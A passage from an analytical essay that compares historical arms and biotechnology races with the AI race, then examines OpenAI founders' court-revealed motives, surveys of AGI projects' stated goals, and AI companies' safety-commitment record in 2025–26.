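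This time the rival was real. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, Soviet physicists had set up a group to design a hydrogen bomb, according to sakharov.space. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, who later became a dissident, believed that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have exploited it (quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*).

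Herbert York nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, so he had no obvious reason to favour the bomb's opponents. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up before the delay mattered. This is compatible with Sakharov's opinion, which was about whether the Soviet Union would have stopped. The case for racing also depended on a Soviet head start being disastrous, which was doubtful because the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs in reserve.

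It is harder to say how much ambition contributed. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super since the middle of the war and lobbied for it persistently, but he also sincerely feared Soviet power. The best-known evidence is Oppenheimer's testimony at a 1954 government hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use only after the technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He also called the 1949 plan for the Super a "tortured thing" and said the much better 1951 design was too sweet to argue about.

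Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to play down his moral objections. But the remark is unflattering to him, and other people's conduct fits it. Fermi had signed a statement calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", yet he spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos calculating whether it would work.

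The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. In 1954 an American test in the Marshall Islands exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who had nothing to gain from either side's lead, and one of the crew died.

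### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could carry nuclear weapons between the two countries in half an hour. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 of them in 1960, and the CIA expected 100. By the end of 1960 it had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the United States had never been behind.

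Better evidence, chiefly satellite photographs, led to the correction. A secret estimate of September 1961, published as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50 and expecting about 250 by mid-1963. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four. The September estimate also counted some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, so the Soviet threat to Europe was real.

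The exaggeration was useful to people on both sides. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president, wanted to show that the government had neglected the country's defences. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" because he wanted Americans to believe the Soviet Union was powerful.

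None of this proves that anyone lied. The Arms Control Association accepts that the motives of the Air Force and the Democrats are hard to establish, and the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Part of the error came from comparing the missiles the Soviet Union could build with those the United States planned to build, a kind of comparison that nearly always makes a rival look frightening. Until January 1960 the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could do, without saying what they would probably do.

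The United States had already begun a large missile programme by the time the evidence was clear, and correcting the error did not undo the build-up. The country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, as well as other types.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. As far as anyone knows, the United States has not restarted it. The country gave up little by stopping. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, generals saw little use for germs that might blow back on their own troops, and officials worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned such weapons for every country that joined.

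The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to persuade the leadership to build weapons using the new genetics. His private motive, which the treaty did not change, was scientific. Political interference had ruined Soviet genetics for decades, and military money offered a way to rebuild the field with him at its head.

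Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He said he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no evidence of it. A defector has reasons to claim that he sincerely believed this, but the mistake is easy to understand because the treaty provided for no routine inspections, so neither side could easily check its assumptions about the other.

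The programme endangered people who lived and worked near its plants. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed in *Science* in 1994 that the plant was the source by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

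### The pause in genetic engineering, and the race for insulin

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus could infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, but to keep holding off on the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

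No one is known to have broken the pause. It lasted only about eight months and covered a few kinds of experiment, so scientists lost little by waiting. Few laboratories had the skills for the work, and their leaders knew one another. Most also depended on public grants, which they could lose. The people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments, which made it hard to accuse them of holding back competitors. The research also offered almost no profit yet.

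That changed within two years. Diabetics were using insulin from pigs and cattle, and bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could provide a new supply. Teams at Harvard, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and at a new company, Genentech, raced to make insulin this way. Early in 1977 the UCSF team put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they had misunderstood its status. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced their success. Nicholas Wade made the breach public in *Science* that autumn, and a Senate subcommittee then questioned the scientists.

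No one was hurt, and the NIH certified the plasmid a few months later. It became a standard laboratory tool. The episode is therefore weak evidence that racing causes disasters, but it shows how soon competition strained rules the field had written for itself.

Genentech won the race to make human insulin in 1978 by building the gene from chemicals, because the rules were more lenient on synthetic genes than on genes taken from human tissue. When the company went public in 1980, its co-founder Herbert Boyer, a professor at UCSF, held a stake worth more than $60 million. Diabetics got a reliable supply of human insulin from 1982, and the feared epidemics never came. Private ambition served the public well here, but luck helped, since nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was so small.

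Berg doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar in a commercial field. In *Nature* in 2008, he urged researchers in public institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the work, as they now do in AI.

### The human genome

Governments and charities began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read all the DNA in a human cell, and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, that promised to do it in three years and to sell access to the results. The public project brought its deadlines forward, and the two sides announced rough drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public project published a much more complete version in 2003.

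Competition sped up the sequencing of the human genome, and the haste did little harm because later work could fill the gaps. The harm to the public came from private ownership. Celera restricted the use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams found 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development on the genes Celera had restricted than on comparable genes that had been public from the start.

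The public Human Genome Project limited the damage by giving its own data away, usually within a day, which reduced what Celera could gain by finishing first. Publishing everything was safe because the sequence itself was not dangerous. A public AI project that released its most capable models the same way would also give them to people who wanted to misuse them.

### The first gene-edited babies

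In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists had widely agreed that it was too early to try this. The editing tool could make unintended changes that the girls might pass on to their own children, and doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child.

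Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethical approval, avoided supervision and sought personal fame and profit. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. The findings suited the Chinese authorities, who preferred to blame one man, and journalists have found signs that public money may have supported the work. But He plainly wanted to be first, and he had arranged publicity before the announcement.

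He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies is the closest historical match to the unilateralist's curse. Nearly everyone who could have edited a baby chose not to, and one optimist decided for the rest. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning and did not raise the alarm in public. A norm among researchers can survive many doubters if they all need the same grants or the same rare equipment, but He needed only a fertility clinic, some volunteers and a cheap editing tool.

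Punishment may have deterred imitators for a time, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. But commercial interest is growing again. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company says it will not try to create a baby until research shows the method is safe.

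### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and every known organism uses the same set. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it. If it escaped and could find enough food, it might spread without limit.

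In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked researchers not to build such bacteria and funders not to support attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Several signatories had worked towards mirror life, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the work. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Some chemists called the danger speculative, or worried that broad rules would block research on mirror-image molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

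No one has announced making a mirror bacterium or planning to defy the call. Restraint has been easy so far because success seemed at least ten years away and no company was counting on it. Drug makers can still use individual mirror-image molecules, so most of the commercial value remains without the bacterium. And since the bacterium could kill its makers along with everyone else, even a selfish laboratory has little reason to make it. Restraint will be harder if the work becomes cheap enough for a small group to try alone.

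### How the races compare with AI

| Race | Funding | Main competitors | Private profit | Ease of verification | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | State | 2, of which 1 soon gave up | Very little | Hard in wartime | Mostly use |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | State | 2 | Little for the scientists | Tests detectable, research not | Use, and fallout from tests |
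| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | State | 2 | Large for contractors | Hard, then fairly easy with satellites | Use |
| Soviet biological weapons | State | 1, plus an imagined rival | Very little | Very hard | Use and leaks |
| Recombinant DNA and insulin | Public, then mixed | A few laboratories, then 3 teams | None, then large | Fairly easy while results were published | Building, as people feared |
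| Human genome | Public and private | 2 | Large, as investors hoped | Easy | Misuse of the data |
| Gene-edited babies | Unclear | 1 known | Possible | Hard | Building |
| Mirror bacteria | Mostly public | None openly trying | Little in prospect | Unclear | Building |
| Strong AI | Mostly private | 3 leaders, several followers | Enormous | Large data centres visible, their use much less so | Building and use |

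Strong AI combines a prize as private as Genentech's with a feared harm on the scale of nuclear war, features that the earlier races mostly had separately. The physicists of 1945 could finish the bomb and leave a government to decide whether to use it, but finishing strong AI may itself cause the disaster if developers can lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues treat this danger as new, since falling behind a rival and provoking a war were familiar dangers of earlier arms races. It also weakens the advisers' reassurance in 1949, because a stockpile kept for retaliation does not protect against a system that nobody controls.

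The nuclear cases give good reason to distrust claims about how close a rival is. Compton, the Air Force and Khrushchev all gained from making the competition look closer than it was, and the error lasted until someone collected better evidence. AI developers and governments now have similar incentives. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so a similar error could last longer.

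Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that an agreement could be verified. They argue that countries have verified arms agreements successfully when the banned activity was easy to tell apart from civilian work and the economy did not depend on it, and that a government project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. This may be true of a secret military project, but it is much less true of the present race, in which companies develop their most powerful systems in the same data centres that serve paying customers.

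The biological cases suggest that people agree to stop much more easily before they are close to a large reward. Berg's colleagues and the mirror-life scientists gave up experiments, while an AI company that paused now would give up revenue. Motives other than money can also keep a project going, as they did in the Manhattan Project, where nobody stood to make a fortune. A state takeover of AI would therefore remove the shareholders but leave curiosity, careers and national rivalry in place.

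### Why famous cases mislead

Writers on AI return to the same few stories, partly because they are dramatic. Races that people quietly abandoned get less attention, and someone who knew only about the American and Soviet nuclear programs would think restraint much rarer than it is. By common estimates, around thirty countries have at some time explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Sweden worked on a bomb for about twenty years, then stopped because it was expensive, politically divisive and less useful than good relations with the United States.

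The historical record is also biased towards reassurance. Historians can only study races that people survived, so the record could not include an extinction even if the risk had been high. Good management and luck may both have contributed to the decades without a nuclear war, but one run of history is not enough to tell how much each did. The cases here are not a random sample either, because they were chosen for resembling AI in some respect. A writer who wanted to argue that ambition is harmless could have chosen vaccines, jet airliners and the transistor.

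A fairer study would define a class of technologies, such as those that experts at the time thought could kill a million people, and then count how often developers raced, stopped or caused harm. Until someone does that, these histories can show how a race starts and how a pause can hold, but not how likely either is.

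## What founders said they wanted: court records, stated goals and surveys

A lawsuit has made private papers of OpenAI's founders public after about ten years. Historians often wait decades for such records from people who built a dangerous technology. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The evidence included emails, text messages and pages from Brockman's diary, much of it from before OpenAI had anything to sell.

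### Keeping AGI away from Google

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk to suggest building it. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up.

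Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, Musk's enmity was high, because he thought a rival's success would be far worse than his own. Nobody was making money from AGI at the time, so the emails support the idea that developers can race hard over who will hold power even when they see no commercial prize. The emails are poor evidence about DeepMind itself, since they record only its competitors' fears. Musk also wrote that month, in an email published by OpenAI (2024), that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", the same rule Arthur Compton had followed about the German bomb.

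Altman's first plan for governing the technology was a committee of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. The five would decide how to use AGI "for the good of the world" whenever that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all." To limit conflicts of interest, Altman wanted researchers' pay not to depend on what they built, and he had promised to support regulation. But neither man suggested asking the public. The committee was never formed, but the exchange shows how people who want to serve everyone can assume that they should decide how to do it.

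The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would benefit humanity and have no obligation to make money. While they were drafting the announcement, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as they got closer to building AI, although sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". These messages don't prove that the founders were insincere, since a sincere ideal can also help with hiring, but they are a reason not to read a mission statement as a plain account of the founders' motives.

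### The fight over who would control it

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they would need billions of dollars for computers and that OpenAI should set up a company to raise the money. They soon quarreled over who would run it.

OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, says he demanded most of the shares, the post of chief executive and full control. Musk's own email supports the claim about control. He wrote in mid-September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI's summary quotes his words about initial control but omits the rest of the sentence, although the full email appears further down the page. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds, based on the company's recollections of private conversations,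 that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They offered to give up shares and personal control to keep working with Musk, but feared that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years keep them from pressing the question of control.

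This email is some of the best evidence in the case because its writers sent it years before anyone sued, admitted something unflattering about themselves and raised the danger of concentrated power with the two people it concerned. But they were also negotiating, and an appeal to principle can help in a negotiation. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. At the trial, Altman gave the same reason for resisting Musk, testifying that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

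In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he came to see his car company, Tesla, as the only hope of competing. Brockman replied with a plan for expanding OpenAI instead. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and OpenAI should let people know that it would not destroy the world in a last-minute race. The passage was about the "moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". Brockman may well have been sincere about safety, but he also saw that it could help OpenAI.

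Musk left the board that February and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By then, seven other OpenAI leaders had left to found Anthropic. Distrust among people who all said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone helped turn one new competitor to Google into three. OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent any single company from controlling AGI, and having more competitors makes such control harder. But in several of the formal models, it also makes each developer less careful.

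### Brockman's diary

Musk's lawyers made heavy use of Brockman's diary. In 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that agreeing to what Musk wanted would destroy both the founders' freedom to decide for themselves and "the economics". That November he wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports these lines from the court order that sent the case to trial. They show that personal wealth was among Brockman's reasons for wanting a company, but not how much it mattered compared with his other reasons.

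OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts from the notes that Musk's lawyers had quoted. The table compares three of the quotations with the surrounding text.

| Quotation | How Musk's lawyers used it | What the longer notes add |
|---|---|---|
| "essentially philanthropic endeavor" (Musk, September 2017) | Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a charity | Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company |
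| "we truly want the b-corp" (Brockman, 6 November 2017) | The others had a secret plan | Earlier in the same notes, Sutskever said he could also be happy in a nonprofit |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" (Brockman, 6 November 2017) | Brockman was worried about hiding the plan | Brockman thought such a promise would be a lie if they set up a company three months later |

A "b-corp" here is a company that can make a profit but also commits itself to a public benefit.

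The longer notes contain evidence for both sides. They show that Musk was willing to give up a purely nonprofit structure, which weakens his complaint. But in them Brockman also admits that "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicts that Musk would be right to say they had not been honest with him about wanting a for-profit company without him. Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it. OpenAI interprets this as a sign of Brockman's conscience and says he then refused to make a false promise, while Musk's side interprets it as a confession.

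Roytburg and OpenAI also disagree about what Musk was told. Roytburg writes that Altman and Brockman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI says that the two men never agreed to commit to the nonprofit on Musk's terms, and that nobody lied to him. Altman did tell Musk in September that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

Each side chose the lines that helped its case. OpenAI's reply omits the question about $1 billion. Musk's lawyers could search years of Brockman's notes for the most embarrassing lines, and most people's diaries would look bad after such a search. People also write down temptations they later reject, so a diary is better evidence of what someone considered than of why they made a decision.

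Brockman's notes also suggest that he wanted to outdo Musk, a motive that has received less attention than the money. After Musk doubted that the others could raise enough in donations, Brockman wrote that success would show him "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". In 2017 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and told the *New Yorker*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept coming back to "How do we win?" Hedley was recalling this years later and had worked for Amodei, who was often at odds with Brockman, but the account is consistent with what Brockman wrote at the time.

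### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk had three years to sue (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder (2026)).

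The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, though both sides have talked as if the verdict settled more than it did. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk called it a technicality and said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The jurors made no finding about Musk's reasons for suing or about whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves in this way.

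Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh says losing parties can very rarely appeal such findings.

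Even a full ruling would have left the founders' motives largely unclear. The court would have had to decide whether their dealings with Musk created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman broke it, but a founder could break a trust for noble reasons or keep it while hoping for a fortune. Musk's motives are just as unclear. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and not to himself, but he also owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI had to break up its business. Two days before the trial, he asked Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that he drop his claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", according to The Next Web. The judge kept this exchange from the jury.

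The trial provided unusually direct support for the claim that a few people decide AI's future. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said it was a reminder that AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). But the documents come mostly from one company's founders. The people who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not on trial, and their private papers might reflect better or worse on them.

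### What AGI projects said in public

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, looked at stated goals across the whole field. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, compiled the first list of its kind, with 45 active projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72. Most of the increase came from better searching, because the researchers counted 70 projects for 2017 when they applied their new methods to that year.

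The researchers read websites, papers and news articles, mostly in English, and sorted each project's stated goals into categories. "Humanitarian" goals were to benefit humanity as a whole, and "intellectualist" goals were to advance knowledge. The other categories were profit, animal welfare, ecocentrism (valuing nature for its own sake) and transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits). Some projects stated more than one goal, and the researchers marked others as unspecified.

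In 2020 more than half of the projects stated humanitarian goals, and intellectual goals were the next most common. About half of the projects belonged to private companies, and many planned to sell AGI as a product, but few stated profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that companies may well seek profit without saying so, and that projects may differ from their public descriptions.

Academic projects mostly said they wanted knowledge, while the humanitarian goals came largely from companies, which had the most obvious reason to want money. Those goals may have been advertising, or people who want to change the world quickly may start companies because universities cannot give them enough money or staff. Counting stated goals cannot show which explanation is right. Statements about safety are slightly more informative, because safety work takes effort. In 2020 most projects showed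 no sign of such work, but one group of companies with humanitarian goals, including OpenAI and DeepMind, did.

The field has changed greatly since these surveys. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts in Lausanne to model the brain, both of which have since ended. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had started. Building a leading model now costs far more than a university or small start-up can afford, so the goals of a few people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google matter much more than those of the dozens of small projects in the surveys. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity. If Baum classified their goals today, they would probably all go in the same category, which would not show which of them would put safety ahead of winning.

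### Do AI leaders believe their own warnings?

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, some commentators suspected a trick. They said talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful, distracts people from present harms, or encourages rules that only the largest companies could meet. In October, Alexander replied that all these explanations are clearly false.

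Part of the reply is that Amodei and Altman expressed fear of AI before they had anything to gain from doing so. In 2013, when he was not working in the technology industry, Amodei had a long discussion about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. Altman's blog post dates from February 2015.

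Alexander also points to people without a company to promote. The 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covered 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who had no tie to a major AI company, began warning about it the same year. Both won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

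The survey is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the fear. It is a less reliable measure of how many researchers share it, because worried people may be more willing to answer and the wording of the question affects their answers. In an earlier round in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question. Academics aren't wholly disinterested either, since the idea that AI might end the world brings their field attention and grants.

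Alexander's evidence makes it very likely that the warnings are sincere. But the worry about private ambition doesn't depend on AI leaders faking their fear, because someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still badly want to be the person who builds it. In 2015, Altman expressed fear of AI and a plan to build AGI in messages only three months apart. If anything, sincerity makes the leaders' position harder to defend, because a person who thinks the risk is 10% and goes ahead has knowingly accepted it on other people's behalf.

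Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, argues that sincere worry and "crass self-interest" are mixed in Amodei and in nearly everyone else. He says evolution gave people both selfish drives and drives to help their group. These drives rarely conflicted in small bands where everyone knew one another, but they often do in a society of millions, and people avoid the discomfort by telling themselves that they are managing the conflict better than they are. On this view, founders tell the stories about their motives that they need to believe, and may be wrong even when they are not lying. Goertzel, who has run AGI projects of his own for many years, says he has caught grandiosity and self-protection in himself more than once.

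This is a plausible account of how honest people can deceive themselves, and it explains why interviewing founders more carefully would reveal little about their motives. But it is too flexible to test, because Goertzel could describe anything Amodei did as a mixture of principle and self-interest. It also applies equally to critics, including Goertzel, who competes with the companies he criticises, so it gives no reason to think that a particular founder is more self-interested than anyone else.

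A more specific argument comes from Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, who compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essays look very different. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four moves in both:

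- Each author says he is no prophet, then prophesies.
- Each presents AGI as the next step in history, so that not building it hardly seems to be an option.
- Each admits to real risks but fits them into a hopeful story.
- Each makes companies like his own seem necessary to a good outcome, without describing them as businesses.

Altman and Amodei are rivals with good reason to sound different, yet both describe a future in which their own company plays a leading part. Barkett concludes that this shared pattern reflects their position and not only their personalities. On this view, anyone who ran such a company would end up describing the future this way, whatever they privately felt.

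The evidence for this is thin, because Barkett interpreted only two essays and knew who had written them. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared commercial pressures may explain part of the resemblance. A stronger test would give essays by executives, academics and critics to readers who did not know who wrote them, and check whether the four moves are more common among people who run AI companies. Many academics who have never run a company also write about AGI as if it were inevitable. Still, the conclusion agrees with the role-playing games described earlier, in which people who worried about AI risk raced once they were playing a company.

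### Choices that cost something

Most people who do important work have several motives, and outsiders can tell which is strongest only when those motives would lead to different choices. Turning down Musk's terms in September 2017 kept AGI out of one man's control, left Altman and Brockman with more authority and preserved Brockman's chance of a fortune. A founder could have made that choice purely out of concern for humanity or purely for money, so it doesn't show which motive was strongest.

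Choices that require a person to give something up are more informative. Altman told Musk in October 2022 that he had no shares in OpenAI and never had. If that was true, money explains little of what he had done up to then, although power and fame might explain a good deal. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, about thirty times the sum he had wondered about in 2017. Musk's lawyer asked him why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). The question was reasonable, though it was meant to embarrass him. Keeping the shares does not prove greed, since he may plan to give them away later, but he has not yet made a choice that would rule greed out.

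Some employees have been willing to lose so much money that it is hard to doubt they meant what they said. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

If the people most troubled by the danger resign, more of the decisions fall to colleagues who are less troubled or who think they can do more good by staying. A company could therefore become more willing to take risks without anyone changing their mind. Samuel Marks's remark that Anthropic's senior staff are the most concerned suggests either that this has not happened there or that the people at the top have found reasons to keep building despite their concern.

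## What the companies did under competition in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies had made most of their safety promises by early 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for what a company must do as its models become more dangerous. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Such promises are easy to keep until a model comes near one of those limits.

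In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

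The clause has some logic, because if a rival's model already helps people make weapons, a second one adds less danger than the first did. But the argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled system is dangerous on its own. The clause also makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, which is how safety declines in the formal models.

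In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it published in August.

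Anthropic kept one of its harder promises in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it turned on the stricter protections its policy required in that case. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the policy's security standard to no longer require protection against the most sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

### Scores for keeping promises

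Sixteen companies had signed up to eight voluntary commitments that the American government drew up in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring sheet to mark each company on what it had publicly disclosed about them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

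A company that protects its weights well but does not disclose its methods would also score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. So the scores measure how much outsiders can check, which is not enough to establish whether the companies kept their word.

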